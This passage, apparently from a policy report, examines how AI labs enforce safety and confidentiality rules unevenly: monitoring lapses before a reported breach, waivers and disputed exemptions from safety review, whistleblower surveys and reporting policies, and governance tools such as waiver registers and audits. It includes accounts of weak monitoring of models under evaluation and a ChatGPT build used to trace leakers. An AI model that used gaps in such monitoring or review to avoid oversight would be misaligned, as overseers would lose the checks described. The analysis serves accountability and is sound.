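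Later evidence suggests they had a point. According to the company's own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. Some monitoring was therefore in place, and the failure lay partly in the response. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance when it replayed the incident. But OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had happened, and a system designed in the spring might have done worse.

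It is unclear which rule, if any, OpenAI broke. Representative Casar's office asked the company about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. If so, the executives may not have needed a waiver, because the rules already allowed this gap in monitoring. But some experts told Nolan (2026) in July that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. Their view is best treated as disputed until someone identifies a requirement that covered these tests.

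OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the employees' warnings, according to the lawmakers. The lawmakers learned of the warnings from the press.

### What staff could see and what they did next

| Episode | Type | Strength of the record | What staff could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India (2022) | Unrecorded breach | Strong, since Microsoft admitted it | Rumours until June 2024 |
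| Additions to GPT-4 that lacked approval | Unrecorded breach if OpenAI released them | Moderate; rests largely on former directors | Probably little outside the leadership |
| Model said to be exempt from review | Attempted exception | Sworn testimony, which Altman disputes | Murati and Kwon knew |
| 20% computing pledge (2023) | Disputed reading | Moderate; no published usage figures | The team saw refused requests |
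| GPT-4o tests (2024) | Disputed reading | Moderate; anonymous staff against the company | The safety team saw the deadline |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Disputed reading | Strong on the wording, open on its meaning | Anyone could read the framework |
| Anthropic's revisions (2024–26) | Rule amended openly | Strong | The text, but not every motive |
| OpenAI's competitor clause (2025) | Rule amended openly | Strong | The text; no announced use |
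| Testing before the Hugging Face breach (2026) | Disputed reading | Strong on the emails, weak on the rule | Few people until September 2026 |

None of these is clearly a recorded waiver. Labs may rarely grant waivers, or they may grant them often and keep the records private. In 2024 Warren's office asked OpenAI to detail every time a product had bypassed its safety protocols and to explain when a product could skip review, but no list of such bypasses is public.

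Leike's departure has the clearest link to an exception because he cited the shortage of computing power himself, though it was one of several complaints. Kokotajlo urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and says that Altman agreed but little changed. He quit the following April and spoke publicly about the India test in June. He told Fortune that the removal of three safety-minded directors after Altman's return "sort of sealed the deal", so the India test was not his only reason for leaving.

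Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the company released version 3.0 of its safety policy. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't name the policy, and the timing alone isn't enough evidence to connect it to his resignation.

The case of the two employees who warned about monitoring most closely matches the worked example of the reporting decision. They reported internally, executives put the launch date first, and the employees later spoke to the Times without permission. But the breach happened after the executives responded and before the employees spoke to the Times. They might have gone to the paper because the executives had dismissed them, because events had proved them right, or because the public had become interested. Two days after the article appeared, OpenAI fired three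 safety researchers over alleged breaches of confidentiality, so within a single week staff could compare how the company treated safety rules and confidentiality rules.

Warren's office observed in 2024 that OpenAI employees seemed to raise safety concerns publicly only after a product was released. That could mean they kept quiet while a warning might still have changed the launch. It could also mean that they were trying internal channels first, or that journalists take little interest in unreleased products.

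All of these people either spoke or left, so staff who knew about an exception and said nothing are missing, just as silent colleagues were missing from Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases. The India test would allow a better comparison, because some OpenAI employees knew about it long before it became public and others did not. If those who knew went on to raise fewer concerns internally than colleagues in similar jobs, or left sooner, that would be evidence that the breach had changed behaviour. OpenAI may still have the records needed to check this.

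## What AI staff and outside raters say about reporting channels

An anonymous survey could reach some of the staff who know about a problem but keep quiet. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has interviewed lab staff and launched a survey of them.

### AIWI's interviews and survey

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports on interviews with current and former staff and contractors. A large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or even that the system was a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on how to report.

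AIWI also quotes two anonymous responses. One person knew little about the company's procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that second fear is common, staff might not report concerns even at a lab that has never fired anyone for doing so.

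These are the most direct statements available on whether lab staff trust their channels, but AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them, or what it means by "a large share". It campaigns for whistleblowers, so people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk to it. It also doesn't report asking interviewees whether they had seen their employer enforce rules unevenly, so the interviews can't show what caused the distrust.

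The 2026 survey is more systematic. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. They cover awareness of the concerns people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and disclosure channels. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work.

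An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. AIWI recruits through entry points that give it a first indication of who is responding, and it asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory responses. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but it also says that one of these checks involves monitoring "metadata on survey completion". This may only mean things like how long people take, but a nervous employee could easily think it means more.

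AIWI has promised a report, but no results are publicly known as of early December 2026. When they appear, they will be hard to interpret, mainly because staff chose whether to respond. Suppose a fifth of lab staff distrust their reporting channel, and 20% of them respond but only 5% of the rest do. Half of the respondents will then distrust the channel. The results could also understate distrust, if the most frightened staff avoid a survey about whistleblowing.

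AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, and its list of topics doesn't include discipline. So the results may show how many people fear reporting, but not whether unfair enforcement caused the fear. If AIWI received enough responses from OpenAI both before and after the 1 October dismissals, comparing them would help answer that question.

### Whom AI whistleblowers told first

AIWI also collects cases, and by March 2026 it had found more than 70 at AI and large technology companies. It had published 22 of them, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. In four of the six named cases, the person raised the concern internally before going outside. AIWI lists the other two, Daniel Kokotajlo and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, as having reported only externally. But Kokotajlo had urged Sam Altman to put more weight on safety a year before leaving OpenAI, so the count may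 miss informal attempts to raise concerns internally.

Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and famous whistleblowers are an unrepresentative group, as Beri and Baker's 30 cases also showed. But the order of events fits a 2021 SEC report, cited by AIWI, in which three-quarters of whistleblower award winners had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

The six fared very differently afterwards. Shane Jones, who complained about violent and sexual images from a Microsoft image generator, still works at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI reports that he remains unemployed. An engineer elsewhere who read both stories would have little idea which outcome to expect.

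Reporting internally first may be riskier than going outside first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Much of that share is expected, because most people report internally first. If 75% of all whistleblowers did so and everyone faced the same risk, they would account for 75% of the retaliation cases. A share of 95% would make their risk about six times that of other whistleblowers (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). This is only a rough illustration, since the two percentages describe different groups. A higher risk would make sense, though, because an employer can hardly punish someone it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to be very cautious about internal channels. If lab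 staff took that advice, executives would hear about fewer problems in time to fix them.

The 16 anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far outpacing disclosure by named people. However, the collection contains anonymous cases from only that one year, so they can't be compared with earlier ones, and in 2024 OpenAI staff were already talking anonymously to reporters about rushed tests. AIWI also says that internal channels were missing, inadequate or implicated in all 16 cases. It relied on public sources and did not contact the companies, so it would seldom know what an anonymous source had tried first.

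In one of those cases, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to look for leakers by comparing news articles with internal material and working out who had seen the leaked information. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to do this. But staff who know about the tool will expect a greater risk of punishment if they disclose information externally, and some may also start to doubt promises of anonymity for internal reports.

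### Safety in numbers

Many lab staff have spoken publicly about AI's dangers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in late July, asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It lists 1,171 signatories from the leading companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the total had passed 1,300 by September.

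Signing took little courage, though, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also published a supportive statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories didn't accuse any company of breaking a rule. The letter shows that many staff will publicly sign a letter about a concern their bosses share, which is much easier than reporting a boss.

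Events at Anthropic in September are better evidence of open dissent. Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Two Anthropic safety team leads then publicly backed some of his claims while still employed there. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans does what they intend. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

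Senior researchers are in a strong position to speak frankly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and are largely free to post their opinions online. Researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. The staff's reported influence looks like the bargaining power in Gehlbach's model, which comes from the damage that leaving would do.

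Workers who are easier to replace are in a weaker position. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers reported that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material. AIWI counts their case as anonymous. If labs tolerate criticism from star researchers that they would punish in a contractor, they are enforcing their rules unevenly by rank, and the researchers' outspokenness is weak evidence that other workers feel safe speaking up.

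Speaking out as a group can make it safer for each employee. If a lab were willing to fire three signers of a letter, chosen at random, each signer's risk of dismissal would be 30% with ten signatures and under 1% with 394, the number of OpenAI signatures on the pacing petition. A lab also couldn't credibly threaten to fire hundreds of researchers, because losing them would put it in serious trouble.

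In practice a lab would be selective about whom it punished. It could look for the organizers, or wait until a signatory broke some other rule. A large number of signatures therefore protects the average signatory much better than it protects whoever wrote the first draft.

A joint letter also shows people that their colleagues agree with them. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made this argument in an earlier 2026 letter about government pressure on AI companies over military uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes it: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They were writing about divisions between companies, but the same thing can happen within one. If everyone on a team thinks a test was rushed but assumes the others are satisfied, nobody mentions it.

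Neither advantage helps the Tarn engineer much. She found a failed safety test recorded as a pass, and perhaps four people know enough to confirm what she found. To collect hundreds of signatures, she would have to tell hundreds of people about an unreleased test, which might break the confidentiality rule. She needs a channel that she can use alone, with a single piece of evidence.

### What the reporting policies promise

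OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit contracts, and replaced it with a much longer version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. They can go to a manager, the legal department or the compliance team, among others, or use the Integrity Line, which lets compliance staff exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. They may also report to regulators and legislators without telling OpenAI. Outside the EU, the policy offers no comparable protection for talking to journalists.

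OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, leaks and improper access to systems. A team, typically compliance, employee relations, security or security's lawyers, investigates whether someone broke a rule, which may lead to disciplinary action. AI safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in launch reviews and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. For these, compliance staff and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says this process is not "a formal investigation".

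Under the written policy, a violation of AI safety policy counts as misconduct only if it was intentional or illegal, but an unauthorized disclosure or mishandling of restricted data counts either way. An engineer who carelessly sends a test result to the wrong person has therefore committed misconduct, while a team that carelessly skips the test has created a safety concern. The wording is stricter about handling information than about safety, although investigators may well consider intent when they decide how to respond to a leak.

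Safety concerns should arguably be treated more gently than misconduct reports. Many are disagreements in which nobody has done anything wrong, and people might raise fewer of them if each one became an accusation against a colleague. But OpenAI's gentler process for safety concerns also gives reporters fewer commitments. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to say when the review has ended.

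OpenAI defines retaliation to include subtle forms such as isolating someone, which should reassure the person who told AIWI they feared indirect consequences. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a bad performance review is one of the easiest ways to disguise retaliation.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

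At Anthropic, reports of breaches go to the responsible scaling officer (Jared Kaplan when the policy came out), or to the company's president if they concern that officer's conduct. In the version of the safety framework that Stelling and colleagues studied, the officer also approved relevant training and deployment decisions. An engineer who thinks a release broke the rules might therefore be reporting it to the person who approved it, unless she makes the report about that person's conduct.

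The other large American labs disclose less. The table compares the two published policies with what Google DeepMind and xAI said in 2025 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

| Lab | Who can report | Which concerns count | Anonymous reports | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns and contractors; former staff in parts of the EU | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | Several internal teams for misconduct; compliance staff review safety concerns |
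| Anthropic | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | Breaches of its safety framework | Yes, through NAVEX | Responsible scaling officer, or the president |
| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Legal and framework breaches, wider safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements | Yes | A reporting function that can act without management's approval |
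| xAI | Current employees | Legal violations | Yes, but with no stated technical protection | A reporting function that can act without management's approval |

Of the companies that answered, Google offered reporters the most. It said they would get an outcome within 90 days and could go to regulators if it missed its deadlines. Google called its policy public because its code of conduct is public, but AIWI counts the policy as unpublished because the detailed policies are internal. AIWI also cites a Dutch evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies, which put Google in the bottom three.

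xAI's answers changed quickly. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it did not allow anonymous reports and that management had to approve each investigation. By November both answers had reversed. Over the same months, the concerns it said it covered shrank from four kinds, including credible safety concerns that broke no specific policy, to violations of the law alone. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or different people may have filled in the form. Its staff could check, but outsiders can't.

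Meta has not published a full policy either, according to AIWI. For its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, about publishing one, and neither answered. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

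As of January 2026, none of these companies regularly published what happened to the reports it received. AIWI wants them to release the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and the share of people filing reports who later left. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system and having it reviewed internally and externally. It has also informally shared some usage information with METR, but has not promised to publish regular figures.

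### How outsiders score the policies

Three outside groups have rated these policies. Stelling and colleagues included speak-up culture in their December 2025 study of safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on it with 90% each, compared with Anthropic's overall score of 34%. Anthropic earned its 90% by promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no nondisparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

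Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a framework contains commitments, not how good those commitments are, and that documents may not reflect actual practice. A promise of anonymity would count toward the score even if nobody had ever used the reporting channel.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on public evidence and companies' survey answers, which a panel of seven experts graded. Three of the four indicators in its governance and accountability category are about whistleblowing: how public the policy is, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth covers the company's legal structure.

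| Company | Governance and accountability grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |

Reviewers grade the category as a whole and choose their own weights, so Anthropic's B could reflect its legal structure as much as its reporting channel. They also saw no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the warnings that executives set aside before the Hugging Face breach, which became public in September, or the October dismissals.

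Meta's grade shows why a rating should include a company's track record. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a nondisparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent. Current staff could learn more from Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, than from the policy. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting her critical book about the company.

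AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addresses eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent the company on the 2024 version. AIWI calls the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, but finds no appeal for people who disagree with an outcome, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and too little detail to tell how independent the compliance team is. It credits OpenAI with the new deadlines but doesn't mention that they appear only in the section on misconduct.

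Agreement between these raters is weaker evidence than it seems because their work is not fully independent. AIWI supported the Future of Life Institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data to check OpenAI's 2024 policy. The institute says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It asked whether policies protected disclosure to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "full", but added a note that mentioned only government agencies.

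### Why a good policy may not earn trust

AIWI praised OpenAI's policy, but on the same page it advised insiders to consult an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally, and to look at how their company had treated people who spoke up in the past. This advice is sensible, and it shows why a rating of a policy's text can't measure whether employees trust the reporting channel. To trust it, an employee has to know that the channel exists, believe that someone will act on her report, and expect to keep her job afterwards. A single dismissal can quickly change the last two beliefs, even if the policy stays the same.

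Staff at a lab with a poor written policy may still report problems freely because they trust their manager. A rater who read only the policy would give that lab a low rating.

Even the usage figures that AIWI wants labs to publish would need careful reading. AIWI treats the share of anonymous reports as an indicator of trust, but a rise from 20% to 60% after a dismissal might mean that staff had become more afraid to give their names, or that they had become more confident that the hotline was anonymous. To find out which, a lab would have to ask its staff, including those who had never reported anything, and persuade them that it couldn't trace their answers.

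## Company rules that limit uneven enforcement

Staff can learn from a reporting policy where to raise a concern, but usually not how the company decides whom to punish or who may waive a safety rule. Airlines, hospitals, public companies and nuclear plants have tried more specific rules for those decisions. No known study has tested such rules in AI labs, and some have worked badly elsewhere.

### Deciding whom to punish

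Under a just culture, a company settles in advance which errors and violations it will punish, so that people can safely report the rest. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, rejected the two simplest policies. Punishing every unsafe act would be unfair to people who had made an ordinary slip. Pardoning everything would have no credibility with the workforce, who usually know very well who the habitual rule-benders are. He proposed a decision tree for judging each act that contributed to an accident or a near miss:

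1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something close to it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken drugs or alcohol? Medicine for an illness is less blameworthy. Reason's example is a co-pilot who misheard an altitude while dosing himself for a tapeworm, and whose Boeing 747 came within about 200 feet of the ground near Nairobi.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the fault lies more with the system.
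4. Would someone with similar qualifications and experience have done the same thing? Reason took this substitution test from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, the error is probably blameless. If it is no, the company should look for gaps in training or selection before it concludes that the person was negligent.
5. Has the person made similar errors before? A history of them doesn't add to the blame, but it may be a reason for retraining.

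James Reason suggests having a "jury" of the person's peers answer the questions about procedures and substitution. He estimates, from experience and not a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The decision tree mainly protects people against uneven treatment by rank and viewpoint, because managers must answer the same questions about an executive as about a junior critic.

By 1997 several American airlines were using a related method, devised by the engineer David Marx, when they considered disciplining aircraft maintenance staff, and the machinists' union backed it. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) introduced its own decision tree after auditors found that hospitals had excluded more than 1,000 clinical staff from work between April 2001 and July 2002, at an estimated cost of £29 million. According to Personnel Today, some of those exclusions went ahead despite evidence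 that the system was at fault. A later version, NHS England's *A just culture guide*, was meant to get managers to treat staff consistently whatever their profession or background.

The current version is NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025). Managers may use it only if an ongoing investigation of the wider system has raised concerns about one person's conduct. NHS England requires a patient safety specialist and a workforce specialist to use it together, so a manager can't settle a case alone.

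People asked the same questions may still give different answers. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed videos of realistic incidents to 449 people in Spain, mostly health professionals. Participants labelled each unsafe act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their labels matched the researchers' 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. For acts the researchers considered reckless, they matched 67.4% of the time.

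A trained panel might agree more often. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and excluded anyone who had sat on a formal patient safety or just culture committee. But they left out fatal incidents, which would probably have made judgments harsher. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* warns that hindsight bias skews judgment according to how badly an event turned out. At a lab, a leak that reached the newspapers would look more reckless than an identical one that nobody noticed.

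### A message on the wrong app

Suppose Tarn has hired an outside group to evaluate its next model and has made one of its researchers the group's contact. Late on a Friday, an evaluator asks her which version produced a strange result. Tarn's approved workspace has locked the evaluator out, so the researcher replies on a messaging app that Tarn doesn't allow. Her message gives the version number and two sentences about the result. On Monday the security team finds out, and the vice president whose launch depends on the evaluation wants her fired.

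Tarn first tells her in writing which message is the problem and which rule it broke. If security is worried, it can suspend her access while she stays on full pay.

The investigator can't be anyone who reports to her manager or the vice president. If the chief executive also wants the launch to go ahead, a human resources officer who reports to the chief executive isn't independent either, so a board committee should appoint someone else.

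The investigator then works through Reason's questions. The researcher meant to send the message but not to cause harm, and she was sober. She knew the app was forbidden, so a lot depends on whether the approved channel was workable. According to the logs, the workspace had shut the evaluator out for nine hours and the help desk had closed for the weekend. That suggests the system induced the violation, which Reason places in a grey area that calls for careful judgement. The investigator asks five colleagues who also work with outside groups whether they would have waited until Monday, and four say no.

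The comparator review comes next. Someone who had no part in the investigation collects earlier cases in which staff used forbidden apps to message approved outsiders, and removes the names, ranks and opinions. Suppose there are eight. Six people got a reminder, one got a written warning for a second offence, and a director got nothing. To dismiss the researcher, Tarn would have to show how her case differs from the other eight. The lack of action against the director doesn't excuse the researcher, but Tarn should find out why it happened.

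Tarn sends her a reminder and repairs the workspace. It gives her the findings and reasons in writing, and she can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and has the power to change it. The result might have been different if the workspace had been working and she had chosen the app because it deletes messages. If she had attached the model's design, the breach would have been serious whichever app she used.

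The comparator file contains only the people Tarn caught, so it will include few directors if security never looks at their phones. Searching more phones would fix that but would considerably reduce privacy.

The substitution test can also excuse bad habits. If everyone on a team skips a tedious biosecurity test, any one of them can truthfully say that a colleague would have done the same. The substitution test would likewise have excused workers who broke the no-smoking rule at Gouldner's gypsum plant. Excusing each person makes sense only if Tarn then changes the biosecurity test or the deadlines that lead people to skip it.

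Reason designed the tree for unsafe acts, and it handles deliberate disclosure poorly. If a researcher knowingly breaks a clear and workable confidentiality rule to warn a regulator, the tree would class her act as possible recklessness, even though her purpose was safety. A lab needs a separate rule for such cases.

### Enron's waivers

A disciplinary procedure doesn't help when leaders exempt one of their own from a rule, because no one has broken it. The American energy company Enron did this three times before it collapsed in 2001. Its code of conduct forbade employees to profit personally from firms that did business with it, unless the chief executive decided the arrangement wouldn't harm the company. In 1999 and 2000, the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, and then the board waived this rule so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could set up private funds that traded with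 Enron.

A U.S. Senate investigation found that the directors approved the first waiver in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The proposal for the first fund included no controls on Fastow's conflict of interest, and the proposal for the second had only one. An accountant at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had written "Conflicts galore" in an internal email. The funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

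Two directors later maintained that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it, since the code itself allowed for exceptions. But the presentations they approved had explicitly asked for a waiver. The same distinction later defeated the law that Congress passed in response.

### What happened to the disclosure rule

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 targets uneven enforcement by rank. A public company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, and explain why if it doesn't. The SEC extended this requirement to chief executives. If the company lets one of these officers depart from the code, it must publish the officer's name, the date and the nature of the waiver in a filing or on its website. The SEC now allows four business days for this.

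The SEC defined a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. It also defined an implicit waiver, which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. If a lab had such a rule, ignoring a known breach would count as permitting it.

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that 200 randomly chosen companies had disclosed only one waiver between them in five years. By checking other filings, they identified 33 apparent violations of the disclosure rule. In another 70 instances, a company had avoided violating the rule by weakening its code so that it no longer banned conflicts like Fastow's. Across all public companies, they found only 36 waivers filed with the SEC in six years, and investors generally didn't react to them.

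In *Placebo Statutes?*, a reply to that article, Langevoort (2010) explains how lawyers interpreted the rule in a way that left it with little effect. Suppose a code allows a conflict of interest if independent directors approve it as fair. Their approval could count as either a waiver of the code or compliance with it. An influential committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC that deciding the code permits something is not a waiver. The SEC neither agreed nor objected. Langevoort suspects that this reading then spread quickly among securities lawyers, and he knows of no prominent case in which the SEC challenged it. He is less inclined than Rodrigues and Stegemoller to blame the lawyers or the SEC, because Congress could have written "approval".

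Any rule about safety waivers would have the same gap. When critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, the company answered that the requirement didn't apply to that model. A register that recorded only what a lab itself called a waiver would omit that decision. Rodrigues also warns in *From Loyalty to Conflict* that companies may weaken their codes to have fewer waivers to disclose, and a lab could do the same to its safety framework.

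### A register of safety waivers

A register for safety frameworks should therefore include, along with formal waivers, any decision made over a review panel member's objection that a rule doesn't apply to a model, and any known breach that nobody has acted on within, say, ten days. It should also list changes to the framework, so that readers can see when a lab has removed a rule that it would otherwise have had to waive. Here is how Tarn might record its September release, in which the chief executive let a model ship with one biosecurity test unfinished.

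| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No model goes to customers until staff have finished the biosecurity tests and the review panel has read the results |
| Departure | Release with one of six tests unfinished |
| Requested by | Vice president for product, 9 September |
| Reason | A competitor is about to launch. There is no new evidence about the test |
| Earlier cases | In March the panel held back a release for two weeks over the same test |
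| Panel's view | Four against, two in favour |
| Approved by | Chief executive, 11 September |
| Conditions | Block detailed biology questions until the test is complete |
| Expiry | 25 September. If the test is still unfinished, Tarn withdraws the model |
| Who knows | Board, 11 September; all staff, 12 September; public summary, 2 October |
| What happened next | Staff finished the test on 22 September and found one weakness, which they fixed |

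The row for earlier cases is meant to show whether enforcement has been uneven over time. Tarn's chief executive may have a good explanation for any difference from March, but has to give it. The expiry date keeps a two-week exception from becoming permanent unnoticed, and the last row lets staff see whether past waivers were safe.

Publishing an entry immediately could show attackers which safeguard is missing, so the public summary should wait until the gap has closed. Staff would see the entry earlier, and one of them might leak it. A register also makes an honest lab look bad, because a company with strict rules and five recorded waivers will get worse press coverage than one with vague rules and none, even though it may well be safer. Enron's directors wrote their waivers down and the arrangement still went ahead, so a register also needs somebody outside the chain of command who reads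 the entries and can object.

### Auditors inside and outside the company

An internal audit team is one possible way to limit uneven enforcement. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a model, common at listed companies, that divides responsibility for risk into three lines. At a lab, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the safety, security and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. The third would be internal audit, which takes no part in that work, reports directly to the board, and checks whether the other two lines are doing what they should. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

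An internal audit team is well placed to detect whether a company enforces some kinds of rule more strictly than others, which the disciplinary procedure and the register largely miss. Tarn's auditors could take 20 suspected leaks and 20 suspected breaches of the safety framework, and record how long Tarn took to open each investigation, who ran it, and what happened to the people responsible. Leaks are easier to prove, so the auditors should pay most attention to cases in which the facts were clear. If Tarn punished 15 of 16 proven leaks but only 1 of 12 proven safety breaches, the board would need to explain the difference.

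The evidence for internal audit comes from companies other than AI labs. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He warns that it adds friction, that senior managers can gain control of it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. AI labs have been slow to promise it. Of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got 0% for internal audit.

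A lab can also have outsiders check whether it follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, report that Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. The reviewer turns each promise in the framework into something it can check, then examines documents and systems and interviews staff. Accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but understand little about advanced AI, while groups such as METR understand advanced AI but know little about running compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two.

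Research from other fields suggests that people do better work when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior managers. But whatever keeps people from reporting problems internally may also keep them from telling a reviewer. A review would therefore probably work worst at the labs that most need it, unless its interviews were confidential.

How much a review achieves depends heavily on its terms. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as published policies and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to wait for the result before any release. In the most thorough version, reviewers examine technical systems every year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A lab could choose the basic version and still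 tell the public that independent experts had reviewed its safety practices.

Reviewers also have a financial reason to be lenient with a big client. Arthur Andersen's own risk analyses put Enron in the highest-risk category, and in February 2001 senior partners met to decide whether to keep it as a client, and chose to do so. According to the U.S. Senate report, the firm gave Enron a clean audit opinion every year.

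### A route to the board and published figures

A direct route to the board for concerns about the people who run the company works only if someone else receives the report. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, sent her concerns about its accounting to the board's chairman, Lay, who had approved Fastow's waivers. A better design would name an independent director or the head of internal audit as the recipient, give that person a lawyer and a budget, and require a written answer by a fixed date.

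The directors also have to be willing to act. Andersen told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". According to the U.S. Senate report, no director objected or asked for a second opinion. At a lab, a director who hears that a safety test was inadequate may understand the test less well than the executives who defend it. Internal auditors could help by checking the claim before the board meets.

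If a lab published figures on complaints, staff could judge the system without knowing anyone who had used it. The lab would have to break the figures down by the kind of rule and the rank of the accused, because the totals that campaigners usually ask for reveal little about fairness. Tarn might report that it had upheld 14 of 30 complaints about junior staff and none of nine about executives. The gap could have innocent causes, such as weaker complaints about executives, but staff would know to ask about it. Nine complaints might be few enough to identify people in a small company, so Tarn could combine several years of figures.

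### The nuclear regulator's policy

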